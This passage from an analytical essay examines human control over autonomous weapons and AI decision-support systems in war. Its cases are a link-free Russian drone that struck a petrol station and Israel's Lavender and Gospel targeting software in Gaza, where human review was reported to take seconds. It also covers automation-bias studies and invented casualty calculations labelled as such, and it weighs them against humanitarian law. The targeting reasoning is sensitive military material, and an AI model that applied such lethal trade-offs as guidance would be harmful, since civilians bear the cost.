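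The drone used in this strike was built without a link to an operator, so the case differs from one in which a commander needs autonomy to get past jamming. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (2026) explains that this design is attractive militarily because defenders have no signal to jam or detect. The lack of a signal also left people on the ground without a warning. The station was a fixed site that planners could study for as long as they liked, so the attack was not urgent in the way that an attack on a tank about to fire would be.

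More importantly, a commander can appeal to the needs of a mission only if the mission is lawful. A petrol station is normally a civilian object. It could become a military objective if, for example, army vehicles were refuelling there, but Meduza reports no such use. Even if the station had been a military objective, the attackers would have had to weigh the danger of blowing up propane tanks in a city. If it was a civilian object, the attack would have been unlawful even if a pilot had controlled the drone over a perfect link. The choice of target does not look like a single software error, either. Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) cites Beskrestnov's statement that Russian troops had used V2U drones against petrol stations in Kharkiv in May.

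The strike does show how the technology can endanger people in a city. Software can learn to find a propane tank by its distinctive shape, but the shape gives no information about who is filling up a car beside it. When the drone could not get past the building, nobody could steer it away, stop it from exploding or recall the rest of the group.

Under Carey's scheme, a careful commander would have put the petrol station in a cell where a drone without a link could not attack. A commander who wanted to burn the station could have drawn the map to allow the attack, and the scheme would then mainly have recorded who drew it.

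## Computer-generated targets in Gaza: human review cut to seconds

Some Israeli officers who chose targets for air strikes in Gaza have told journalists that, in the weeks after the Hamas-led attack on Israel of 7 October 2023, they spent only seconds checking each person on a computer-generated list because their commanders wanted more targets. Formally, a person still approved each strike. Drone pilots in Ukraine often lose control to jamming, but these officers worked at bases, where nobody could jam them.

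### From a name on a list to a strike

The Israeli programs Lavender and the Gospel are decision-support systems, which analyse data and make recommendations that a person can accept or reject. They are not autonomous weapons, because people choose the building and an air crew bombs it. They belong at level 2 or 3 on Sharkey's scale, where a program proposes targets and a person selects or approves them.

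The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets. The Washington Post, which interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the programs, describes it as software built on hundreds of algorithms that search intercepted messages, satellite images and social networks for tunnels, rockets and other military targets. It can detect small changes in farmland where Hamas may have buried a launcher. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer then adds it to a "target bank".

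Israel wanted such software because its air force had run out of targets in earlier conflicts, according to *Israel's Targeting AI*, a commentary from the British defence research institute RUSI. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in 2021 the new system produced 100 in a day. +972 Magazine's *A mass assassination factory* quotes him and a former intelligence officer, who said the emphasis was on "quantity and not on quality".

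Lavender marks people. +972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew-language site Local Call, describes how a name led to a strike early in the war:

1. The software compares data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents with data on known militants, and gives almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or often changing phones, can raise the score.
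2. Officers set a threshold, and everyone above it becomes a potential target.
3. An officer checks the name.
4. Officers enter the name into tracking software, such as a program called "Where's Daddy?", which alerts them when the person seems to have come home.
5. Officers choose a bomb and compare the number of civilians they expect it to kill with the number their orders allow.
6. The air force bombs the house.

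### The figures and who supplied them

The investigation is based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Fortune (2024) could not verify their claims. Some of the best-known figures are better supported than others.

Four of the six said Lavender had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. One of the officers, "B.", said this was the peak and that the total changed constantly with the threshold for marking someone. On days with too few targets, officers lowered the threshold, and the software then proposed police officers and civil defence workers. The total therefore depended on the threshold as well as on how many fighters Hamas had. A legal analysis from the Lieber Institute gives the figure as "at least 37,000", although B. described it as the peak.

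The 20-second figure comes only from B., who was describing his own routine. He listened to a voice to confirm that the target was a man, since the army assumed that the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad had no women. He did this dozens of times a day and said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The 20 seconds covered only this check, and someone then still had to estimate the harm to civilians.

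According to the officers, the error rate of about 10 per cent comes from the army's own check. Staff examined a random sample of several hundred people and found that Lavender had correctly identified 90 per cent as affiliated with Hamas. After this check, about two weeks into the war, the army allowed officers to adopt the list without looking at the underlying intelligence. If the error rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 would have been wrongly marked. For a sample of 300, the margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points either way.

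The staff measured whether people were linked to Hamas, which is a bigger problem than the size of the sample. Hamas also governed Gaza, and working for a government does not make a civilian a lawful target. Lowering the threshold after the check would probably have raised the error rate. Listening for a male voice could not reveal that the software had marked the wrong man. According to B., most mistakes occurred because a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else.

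One officer said the army would accept killing up to 15 civilians along with one junior militant, and another said up to 20. Later reporting supports the higher figure. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation based on dozens of military records and more than 100 interviews with soldiers and officials, describes an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October. The order let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. In earlier campaigns the limit had often been zero, sometimes five, and only rarely ten or more. The military halved the limit for many low-ranking targets from November. A fixed limit cannot replace a proportionality assessment, which depends on the value of the particular target.

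The officers' accounts also conflict on timing. One, "E.", said the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two, but others said the army began adopting Lavender's list automatically about two weeks into the war. If both are right, the heaviest bombing of junior militants was largely over before officers stopped checking the list.

### The Israeli military's account

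The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) reproduces the military's reply, which said Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and not a list of confirmed operatives it could attack. The military denied using artificial intelligence to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It said its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the legal definition, and require a separate assessment of military advantage and civilian harm for each target. According to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024), the military does not appear to deny that it uses digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

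The denial about prediction is hard to accept. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the colonel in charge of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described software that ranked people by how closely they resembled known militants. His team then set a threshold. He also insisted that people made the final decisions.

The dispute about human review is less clear-cut, because the military describes its rules while the officers recount what they did. Sixteen soldiers and officials told Kingsley about databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses, including one code-named Lavender. Their description is close to the military's. But at least eight officers said the amount of checking varied between units. Some units confirmed someone as a militant only after hearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said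 that in other units, a listing in Lavender was enough. The military replied that this was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

The Washington Post reports that vetting took from three minutes to five hours. Two people said the military had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to support a Lavender prediction, and cut this to one when the war began. A soldier said some poorly trained troops in the Gaza division attacked people without corroboration. Another person said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target was male.

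*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) concludes in a footnote that the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were "likely incorrect", and argues that the use of Lavender reflected how much certainty commanders demanded. It cites the Post's investigation, which suggests that many reviews took longer but also contains the testimony about checking only that the target was male. Most plausibly, some units reviewed targets in seconds for part of the war, while others checked much more thoroughly. If commanders knowingly accepted less certainty, they bear more of the responsibility, but the people on the list were no better protected.

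Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four of the military's digital tools and found that they used faulty data and inexact approximations, which risked violations of IHL. The RUSI commentary *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* judges that the military used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but cautions that nobody can fully test the claims without access to the systems.

### The hours a longer review would need

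By the military's count, Israel attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 429 a day. In the 11-day war of 2021, it attacked about 136 a day. The table shows the working hours needed to review 1,000 targets, the whole Lavender list at its peak, and one day's targets at the 2023 rate.

| Review per target | 1,000 targets | 37,000 targets | 429 targets (one day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 206 hours | 2.4 hours |
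| 10 minutes | 167 hours | 6,167 hours | 71 hours |
| 1 hour | 1,000 hours | 37,000 hours | 429 hours |

At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 1,000 targets in a single eight-hour shift. At ten minutes each, the review would take 21 shifts, and at an hour each it would take 125.

These are large differences, but the longer reviews do not look impossible. To keep up with 429 targets a day, the military would have needed nine people on eight-hour shifts at ten minutes per target, or 54 people at an hour per target. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the military's "target factory" around the clock. Many of them had other work, and Unit 8200 had cut its Arabic specialists before the war, so suitable reviewers may have been scarce. Reviewing the entire Lavender list at an hour per name would have taken 15 days, even with 100 people on duty day and night doing nothing else.

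If 100 of every 1,000 names are wrong and an hour's review of each name finds all 100, reviewers would spend ten hours for each mistake they found. That is little work to save a person's life, let alone the lives of the family in the house, though no real review would find every mistake.

Extra time helps only if the reviewer can use it to learn something. Officers told Kingsley that they could try to trace the phones of everyone known to have lived in a building before the war, which might take more than an hour. When they lacked the time, they used a simple model that divided Gaza into 620 sectors, estimated from phone signals what share of residents had left each sector, and applied the sector's rate to the target's building. Power cuts could make a crowded building look empty.

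Information also goes out of date. In mid-November 2023, the air force tried to kill a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad seven hours after officers had last checked where he was and who was with him. He had left, and the strike killed two women. A brief check just before the strike might have saved them, but an hour of careful review that morning would not have.

### Whether the pace was part of the mission

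One intelligence officer defended the limited checks, telling +972 Magazine that an army at war has no time to examine every target, so it must accept some errors when targeting junior militants. A senior officer told Kingsley that the leadership had changed the rules because it believed Israel's existence was at stake and also feared an invasion from Lebanon. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington policy group, told the Post that Israel could shorten the war and reduce casualties by destroying enemy capabilities faster.

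Speed can have military value of its own. If an army strikes 50 rocket launchers at once, none of the crews can fire or move in response to the first explosion. Delaying half of those strikes by an hour might make the whole attack fail.

That argument is much weaker for a junior militant at home in bed. According to +972 Magazine's sources, the army usually bombed such men at night, with their families present, because they were easiest to find at home. Someone who regularly sleeps at home will often be there the next night too. Displacement made this less certain as the war went on, but the army would seldom have lost a target for good by taking ten minutes to review the strike.

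A review also gives the target no warning, unlike some other precautions. In 2014 the Israeli military targeted Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in Islamic Jihad, at a house. Before bombing it, the military phoned his neighbours and dropped a small projectile on the roof, and everyone got out, including al-Najjar. In October 2023 it gave no warning before bombing the house he was visiting, and killed him and 20 of his relatives. If the mission was to kill him, a warning did conflict with it, but checking the intelligence for longer would not have risked alerting him.

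The army's choice of weapons suggests that it did not value these targets highly. Three officers told +972 Magazine that the army attacked junior militants only with unguided bombs, to save the expensive guided ones. E. said that the army later stopped attacking them mainly to save munitions. The military says that most of its munitions were precision-guided, which could be true even if it used unguided bombs on junior targets. A commander who will not use a guided bomb on a target will struggle to show that the target is too important for the attack to wait ten minutes.

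Officers also describe commanders treating the number of targets as a goal. Five told Kingsley that many intelligence officers were encouraged to propose a certain number of targets each day, and B. recalled superiors shouting for more. If a commander defines the mission as 400 strikes a day, any check that takes time can make the mission fail, just as a narrow description of the launcher mission made the radio link infeasible. But the number of strikes is only a means to a military result. Unless the strikes have to happen close together, as with the rocket launchers, a high rate is a choice about how to fight. The commander still has to explain what the army would have lost by delaying a particular strike.

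### How often people catch a computer's mistakes

Automation bias, Sharkey's reason for rejecting level 3, can make even a sincere review ineffective. People may act on a computer's wrong advice (an error of commission) or miss a problem because the computer raised no alert (an error of omission). Kahn and colleagues cite research that found people make more of these errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. In the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, Jensen and Sharp similarly expect people to become more reluctant to overrule autonomous weapons as the weapons improve. Reviewers who believe a system is right 90 per cent of the time could therefore find its remaining errors harder to catch.

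Kahn and colleagues tested 236 West Point cadets in 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public, aged 25 or younger and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy by looking at the shape of its wings and tail. An adviser described as either an AI or a human analyst then gave a recommendation, which was sometimes wrong, and participants could change their answer.

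In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, against 9.0 per cent for the public. Those percentages appear to include trials where the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of switching was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, according to the paper's statistical model. The paper suggests that military education and training in AI may explain the difference, but the experiment cannot isolate the effect of either.

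The authors report that both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This probably exaggerates their distrust, because the count seems to include cadets whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so counting every easier round with advice would give about 524 trials, close to the 516 the authors counted.

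Everyone in this experiment worked under time pressure, so it cannot isolate the effect of that pressure. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, compared work with and without a time limit. They asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate in front of them. Half the images had a time limit. The AI improved the experts' performance overall, but in about 7 per cent of cases wrong advice led them to abandon an initially correct estimate. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger, because the experts relied more heavily on the AI when they were short of time. Some earlier studies found more reliance on computers under time pressure, and others found less.

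A reviewer in Gaza who had to estimate how many civilians were in a building faced a similar task, and haste might have moved the estimate closer to the computer's number. Deciding whether a man is a militant is different because the answer is either right or wrong, not off by some amount.

The cadets' results are encouraging, but the cadets had advantages that B. did not. They formed their own opinion before they saw the computer's, and they could check its advice against the picture. B. started with a name that Lavender had already marked, and he could not tell from a voice whether the man belonged to Hamas. Even with perfect judgement, he could still have missed nearly every wrongly marked man.

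Officers told +972 Magazine that they were expected to treat Lavender's output almost as an order, so they may have approved targets because of that expectation rather than bias. Kahn and colleagues make the same distinction in general terms, and place the fault with leaders who instruct staff in written procedures to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. In that case, training officers to be sceptical would achieve little unless they also had permission to reject a target.

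Human control can therefore fall a long way while the formal approval step stays in place. An officer who spends an hour on independent intelligence and one who spends 20 seconds checking a voice are both "in the loop", and both are at level 3 on Sharkey's scale. Review time is a useful measure of the difference because commanders can record it and it limits how much checking staff can have done. It needs to be considered together with what reviewers could see and how often they rejected a name. If 10 per cent of names are wrong, an officer who reviews 50 in a day should see about five mistakes, and the chance of seeing none is about 0.5 per cent. At that error rate, a commander whose officers approve all 50, day after day, can be almost certain that they are approving strikes on the wrong people.

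## A constructed attack in a city: keep control, lower it, change the method, or cancel

A commander deciding how much control to keep would want to know how often the attack would succeed with and without an operator, and how often each version would kill the wrong people. In real cases, commanders seldom have all of these figures. The case below and its numbers are invented to show how the considerations fit together, and the numbers are not estimates for any real weapon.

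Enemy soldiers have parked a rocket launcher in a residential district and will drive it away in four minutes. The commander has a loitering munition four kilometres away. At 100 kilometres an hour it needs 2 minutes and 24 seconds to get there, which leaves 96 seconds to search a few streets, find the launcher and dive. In one mode, an operator must approve the target over a radio link that buildings keep interrupting. In the other, the munition has no contact with anyone after launch and strikes the first object that matches the launcher's profile.

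With operator approval, the munition destroys the launcher 30 per cent of the time and hits a wrong target 1 per cent of the time. Without contact, the figures are 75 and 5 per cent. In the remaining attacks it hits nothing. A wrong hit kills four civilians on average.

The expected number of civilian deaths per attack is therefore 0.01 × 4 = 0.04 with approval and 0.05 × 4 = 0.20 without contact. Over 100 attacks, that means 4 deaths and 30 launchers destroyed with approval, and 20 deaths and 75 launchers destroyed without contact. Giving up approval destroys 45 more launchers and kills 16 more civilians, or about 0.36 extra deaths for each extra launcher.

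If the commander can try again, destroying 75 launchers with operator approval would take 250 attacks and kill about 10 people instead of 20. A force with plenty of munitions and a target that keeps coming back can make up for some of the lost success by waiting and attacking again.

These totals leave out people killed near a correctly hit launcher. If each correct hit kills an average of 0.5 civilians, the totals rise to 0.19 deaths per attack with approval and 0.575 without contact, because even correct hits cause explosions in the district. Each extra launcher hit then means about 0.86 additional deaths. An operator may also hold fire while people are walking past. If that reduces the deaths around each correct hit to 0.2 in the approved attacks, the number of additional deaths per extra launcher rises to about 1.06.

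### The same launcher in a field, or about to fire

Now suppose the launcher is in an empty field. The success and error rates stay the same, but few people are nearby, so a wrong hit usually destroys an abandoned vehicle and kills 0.05 people on average. Over 100 attacks, that would mean 0.25 deaths without contact and 0.05 with approval. Attacking without contact would destroy about 225 more launchers for each additional death.

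The third version puts the launcher back in the residential district, where its crew are about to fire on a town and will kill six people on average unless the munition stops them. With approval, the launcher survives 70 per cent of the time, so the expected deaths in the town and the district together are 0.70 × 6 + 0.04 = 4.24. Without contact, it survives 25 per cent of the time, and the expected deaths are 0.25 × 6 + 0.20 = 1.70. In this version, giving up approval saves about 2.5 lives per attack on average.

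Ignoring deaths around correct hits, attacking without contact saves lives overall if a surviving launcher would kill more than 0.36 people on average. A commander who thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that the crew will fire should expect 0.6 deaths in the town, which is above that threshold. Almost any sincere belief that a launcher is about to fire will therefore justify less control on this count, so the basis for that belief matters a great deal. The munition must also arrive in time, and neither mode can stop a crew that will fire in two minutes.

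### What the sums cannot settle

The proportionality rule sets no ratio for weighing lives in the district against lives in the town, so a commander cannot tell from the figure of 2.5 lives saved alone whether the attack is lawful. Stopping a launcher that is about to fire is still a concrete military advantage, whichever side the town is on.

The ICRC asks users of autonomous weapons to ensure that every possible strike will be lawful, and a mistaken strike on a family's lorry is not lawful, however valuable the launcher was. Taken literally, this requirement would rule out even the attack with operator approval, since 1 per cent of those attacks also hit the wrong target. Elsewhere the ICRC asks only that users be able to predict a weapon's effects with a reasonable degree of certainty. That test is more workable, but the ICRC does not say whether an error rate of 5 per cent meets it.

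The commander may not know the error rates well either. A weapon that hits a wrong target 5 per cent of the time has almost a 5 per cent chance of getting through 60 tests without a wrong hit. If it makes five such mistakes in 100 tests, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2 to 11 per cent. If the true rate were 10 per cent, there would be 0.8 deaths for each extra launcher instead of 0.36. Tests on a range in open country may also be a poor guide to how often the weapon would hit wrong targets in a street full of delivery lorries.

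Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, propose a way to handle such doubts, based on methods for assessing climate change risks. They use a grid of severity and likelihood to rate each danger from "negligible" to "extreme". Their illustrative grid is too coarse for this case. Its lowest likelihood band runs from 0 to 20 per cent, so the two modes would get the same rating although one makes five times as many mistakes. The paper presents the grid as a starting point and mentions continuous scales as an alternative.

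Its treatment of weak evidence is more useful. An unlikely event may deserve the same rating as a more likely one if little is known about it. For harm in the most severe category, moving up one likelihood band changes the rating from "low" to "high". A commander with an untested weapon would then have to treat a reported error rate of 5 per cent as if it were higher.

Blanchard and colleagues also accept that no calculation can determine how much risk a community should tolerate. They suggest a formula that multiplies the damage to a principle, such as distinction, by the principle's general importance, then divides the result by the same product for the interest that the weapon serves. They decline to supply numbers because any choice could seem arbitrary. For example, suppose the two principles are equally important in general and the damage scores 4. Two officers who agree on every fact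 could still score the need to destroy the launcher differently. A score of 2 gives a result of 2, which favours protecting civilians, while a score of 16 gives 0.25, which favours attacking.

An average of four deaths per wrong hit can also result from very different dangers. Every wrong hit might kill about four people, or nine out of ten might hit an empty lorry while the tenth hits a shelter and kills 40. In the second case, a commander who knows where the shelter is can remove nearly all the risk by keeping the munition away from it.

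### How a city produces wrong hits

In a city, military and civilian objects stand side by side and often look alike. A military launcher has a distinctive shape, but trucks are harder to tell apart. In an ICRC example, enemy soldiers are using ordinary utility trucks, and an autonomous weapon set to strike those trucks may hit similar ones carrying fleeing civilians. If the commander widened the target profile to include the trucks that supply the launcher, the error rate could rise well above 5 per cent.

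Even a weapon that can land within a metre of its aim point is dangerous in a city, because it can be thrown off course or aimed at the wrong place. Griffiths writes that the many radio signals in a city can disturb a guided weapon's navigation, and that turbulence between tall buildings can blow it off course. Defenders also move often between houses and use existing communication networks to hide their own signals.

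People also move after the launch. During a flight of 2 minutes and 24 seconds, someone walking at 5 kilometres an hour covers 200 metres, and a car at 30 kilometres an hour covers 1.2 kilometres. The commander may have seen an empty street, but anyone from the surrounding blocks could be in it when the munition arrives. The ICRC warns that such changes can invalidate the legal judgement made at activation, and that the danger grows with the size of the area and the length of the operation. An operator who sees the street just before the dive has much newer information, but only for the few seconds they are looking.

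The explosion may also cause harm beyond the street by breaking a water main or cutting the power to a pumping station. The commander must count this harm too if it is foreseeable, and people who depend on medical devices or cannot leave the area are especially exposed to it. Suppose one correct hit in 50 causes a failure that later kills five people. This adds 0.1 deaths per launcher destroyed, or 0.03 per attack with approval and 0.075 per attack without contact. An operator would not help much, because the camera cannot show a buried pipe. Planners could do more if they had prepared a map of the network before the launcher appeared.

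### Surrender and wounds

The launcher's crew are lawful targets until they are hors de combat, which can happen within seconds. Umbrello and Wood's *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status* sets out the test in Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, which protects people who are in the enemy's power, who clearly express an intention to surrender, or who cannot defend themselves because of wounds, sickness or unconsciousness. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. An attacker must spare them if it recognises their condition or should recognise it in the circumstances.

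This would be hard for software to judge. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender and one about to raise it may move in similar ways. A wounded soldier may lie still, gesture incoherently or crawl towards the enemy for help. Even governments disagree about some signals, such as the white flag. According to the ICRC, France and Belgium are among the states that understand it as surrender, while the United States and Canada understand it as a request to talk.

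The munition in this case searches for a launcher, not people, which avoids the worst of the problem. Umbrello and Wood note that harm to someone who is hors de combat does not breach Article 41 if that person was merely near the target. A wounded driver beside the launcher therefore does not make the strike unlawful under that article. The proportionality rule may not protect the driver either, since its text mentions only civilians. An operator could still see the crew walking away with their hands up and decide the strike was no longer needed. If the commander instead used large numbers of munitions that target individual soldiers and cannot recognise a surrender, the ICRC thinks this could amount to waging war on the basis that there will be no survivors, which IHL forbids.

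Umbrello and Wood want to extend the protection further. They imagine tanks in a desert meeting foot soldiers who have only rifles and no radio. Because these soldiers cannot affect the tanks or anyone else, Umbrello and Wood consider them out of combat even though they are armed and have not surrendered. If the tanks are escorting infantry, whom the rifles can kill, the same soldiers are lawful targets. This goes well beyond the usual understanding of the rule, since armies routinely shell troops who cannot hit back. Umbrello and Wood admit that they have no direct answer to one objection of this kind. Their proposal would not protect the launcher's crew, who can kill people many kilometres away.

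They also argue, more practically, that the right settings for a weapon can change from day to day. During a battle for a city, almost every enemy fighter may threaten someone. Once the attackers hold a district, many of the fighters left there may be in the attackers' power. Commanders therefore need to be able to change a weapon's targeting rules quickly, which they cannot do once a munition is out of contact.

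### Five options

The commander has other choices besides the two modes. The table adds three, also with invented figures, and shows what would happen over 100 such opportunities. It again leaves out people killed nearby when an attack hits the correct target.

| Option | Launchers destroyed | Deaths from wrong hits | All civilian deaths if each launcher is about to kill six people in a town |
|---|---|---|---|
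| Keep operator approval | 30 | 4 | 424 |
| No contact after launch | 75 | 20 | 170 |
| No contact, but search only two streets | 60 | 8 | 248 |
| Wait and strike in open country | about 38 | about 0.1 | about 600 |
| Cancel | 0 | 0 | 600 |

If the commander keeps approval, almost a third of attacks still destroy the launcher, so oversight makes success much less likely but not impossible. Whether that justifies giving up approval depends on what is at stake. *Precautions in attack*, an entry in the ICRC's online casebook, lists considerations that may affect whether a precaution is feasible, including the importance and urgency of the target, how close civilians are, the safety of the attacker's own forces and the available alternatives. Here no aircrew are in danger, and the target is urgent only if it will do serious harm before there is another chance to attack it.

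Changing the method can recover much of the lost success. In the third row, the commander still gives up contact but restricts the search to the two streets where the reconnaissance drone saw the launcher, a simple form of the map-based limits proposed for drones in Ukraine. Success falls to 60 per cent and wrong hits to 2 per cent. Compared with operator approval, this method kills about 0.13 more people for each extra launcher destroyed. Searching the whole district would destroy 15 more launchers and kill 12 more people, or 0.8 for each launcher, which the overall average of 0.36 understates.

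A different kind of attack may bring its own dangers. Griffiths considers sending soldiers into a city to capture an enemy commander. They carry small weapons and fire directly at the enemy, so the raid appears to put few civilians at risk. But without armoured vehicles they are easy to ambush, and a team fighting for its life may cause unplanned deaths. Four minutes would also rarely be enough for a raid on the launcher.

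Waiting looks good if the launcher is not about to fire. Under the assumed figures, a reconnaissance drone can follow the launcher into open country half the time, and the munition then succeeds in 75 per cent of attacks. Waiting therefore destroys more launchers than operator approval does in the city, and kills almost nobody. Its success rate stays higher as long as the chance of following the launcher is above 40 per cent. However, waiting is as bad as cancelling if the crew are about to shell a town.

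Cancelling is the only option certain to kill nobody in the district. The choice is easy if the launcher is out of rockets but hard if it is aimed at the town. In cases between these, the enemy may fire the surviving launcher next week and kill people. The commander may count preventing those deaths as a military advantage only if the threat is more specific than a general fear of what the enemy might do later.

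On these numbers, a commander who faces no immediate threat should wait, or keep requiring approval if nobody can follow the launcher. When the crew are about to fire on a town, attacking without contact saves the most lives, provided that the evidence for the threat and for the weapon's error rate is good. The narrower search is a reasonable compromise if the threat is real but smaller. For example, if a surviving launcher would kill an average of 0.5 people, the narrower search leads to 28 total deaths per 100 attacks, compared with 32.5 for the wider search and 39 with approval.

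### When an attacker must cancel

The precautionary standard requires more than comparing options. Under it, a commander should cancel the attack if they can neither keep adequate control nor show that the risk to protected persons is acceptable.

The duty to cancel in Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I applies when it becomes apparent that an attack would be unlawful, and poor control does not by itself make an attack unlawful. If the link fails while the munition is over an empty field, the commander loses a safeguard, but the failure does not show that the attack would be unlawful.

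Diakonia's *IHL principle of precautions in attack*, a guide from a Swedish aid organisation, explains that attackers must still update their estimates of civilian harm as circumstances change. Suppose a commander has given up contact with the weapon, and a minute after the launch the reconnaissance drone shows children coming out of a school beside the launcher. The commander can now see that the attack should be cancelled, but nobody can cancel it. The law cannot demand the impossible at that moment, so any fault must lie in the decision to launch.

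The ICRC holds that, in that earlier decision, nobody may launch a weapon whose effects they cannot foresee, and attackers must preserve the power to cancel. In its view, an attack with an autonomous weapon begins at activation, so the duty to cancel applies throughout the flight. But its proposed treaty rules would require the power to intervene only to the maximum extent feasible. The ICRC therefore does not treat loss of contact alone as sufficient reason to cancel, though it would rule out this attack because civilians are present.

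Supporters of the precautionary standard can argue that the attacker chose the weapon, the mode and the time, and is the only one who could have tested the error rate. The people in the district had no say and may not know that a munition is coming, so it seems fair to make the attacker produce the evidence. The Protocol already has a similar rule for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, which attackers must presume to be civilian if there is doubt. A rule that excused ignorance would also reward armies for not testing their weapons.

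Opponents can reply that armies have never had this kind of control over artillery. Nobody can recall a shell, and no rule requires a gunner to hold fire for that reason. The comparison works well for a munition on a short flight to one street, but badly for one on a long search across a city. A gunner chooses where the shell will land, and it usually arrives within a minute or so, whereas a loitering munition may search for an hour and its commander does not know which object it will strike.

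The harm caused by not attacking is a more serious objection. Blanchard and colleagues count the lost benefits of a weapon among the risks of regulating it too strictly, and Griffiths stresses that armies still have to act in cities even though every operation there is likely to affect civilians. If the launcher is about to kill six people, cancelling because the error rate is uncertain is not the cautious choice for the people in the town. Even at an error rate of 20 per cent, attacking without contact would lead to about 2.3 deaths across the two places, compared with six if the commander cancelled. Cancelling might also teach enemy commanders that a launcher is safe wherever families live nearby.

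If "acceptable" means only that the attack must be proportionate and not indiscriminate, the standard adds only a duty to produce evidence to the existing limits. If it means that the risk must be lower than those limits require, the standard is a new restriction that states have not agreed to. The first reading is easier to defend. It would stop a commander from sending an untested munition into the district to hit a launcher that could be attacked elsewhere the next day. It would still allow an attack to save the town if the commander had test results from similar streets and good evidence that the crew were about to fire.

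Neither version would work if the people in charge believed they had to complete the attack regardless, as the crew did at the Grdelica bridge.

### The freedom not to fire

Everything so far has treated the operator as a means of avoiding mistakes. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) argue that the operator would matter even if the machine made fewer mistakes. Both are law professors in Israel, and Shany is a former member of the UN Human Rights Committee. They assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons can follow IHL at least as well as soldiers.

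Shany and Shereshevsky argue that IHL permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but never obliges them to, so a person can judge an attack lawful and still not carry it out. But an autonomous weapon, once active, will strike whatever fits its instructions, so a war fought with such weapons could use all the force the law allows, against every lawful target, all the time. They believe that even if every strike obeyed the rules, such a war would conflict with the humanitarian ethos of IHL, which treats violence as a regrettable exception.

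Shany and Shereshevsky take an example from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along the top of a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. He did not shoot, partly because the man no longer looked like a "Fascist" but like a fellow creature. Shany and Shereshevsky focus less on Orwell's pity than on his ability to choose. As long as a person makes the final decision, the attacker is more than part of a mechanism, and the target can hope to be spared. They see the possibility of such a choice as part of human dignity.

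Two years earlier, Heller's *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* had argued against relying on compassion. Heller is a professor of international law and a special adviser on war crimes to the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. He points out that IHL does not require compassion towards an enemy who is still a lawful target. Most modern attacks also take place at a distance, and a drone operator sees a smudge on a screen, not a man holding up his trousers. Compassion cannot prevent accidental killings, which Heller considers by far the most common cause of civilian deaths in combat. He cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. Soldiers also feel anger, fear and the desire for revenge as well as mercy.

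Sparing an enemy can also lead to other people's deaths. Heller retells a story from Anzio in 1944, where British soldiers saw a German enjoying the spring weather in full view and scared him away instead of shooting him. Their sergeant was annoyed because the man could now tell his friends where the British trenches were. Nobody could know whom he might kill later. Similarly, if an operator spares the launcher's crew, people in the town may die as a result.

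Heller makes a strong case against the claim that compassion makes war safer for civilians. His case is less effective against Shany and Shereshevsky, who do not rely on that claim and say that a choice has value even if people seldom use it to show mercy. But his point about distance still weakens their argument in practice. An operator with a few seconds to approve an attack on a blurred shape has little opportunity to reflect, and the launcher's crew do not know that anyone is looking at them.

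In the invented case, the two arguments lead to the same choice for the ordinary attack on a launcher that poses no immediate threat. Heller would recognise the benefit of having the operator look at the target, which reduces wrong hits from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. The arguments would differ if engineers improved the software until it hit a wrong target in only 0.5 per cent of attacks. Heller's reasoning would then favour attacking without contact, because this would destroy more launchers and cause half as many deaths from wrong hits. Shany and Shereshevsky would still see a loss, though they concede that it could be justified if the weapons dramatically outperformed people. They also accept that their argument would be weaker against a machine programmed to hold back as people sometimes do.

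Their reasoning does reveal a bias in the table above. If an operator sees the launcher's crew eating lunch with their backs turned and decides not to kill them, the table counts that as a failed attack. A commander who judges operators by their success rate would discourage the restraint that Shany and Shereshevsky want to protect.

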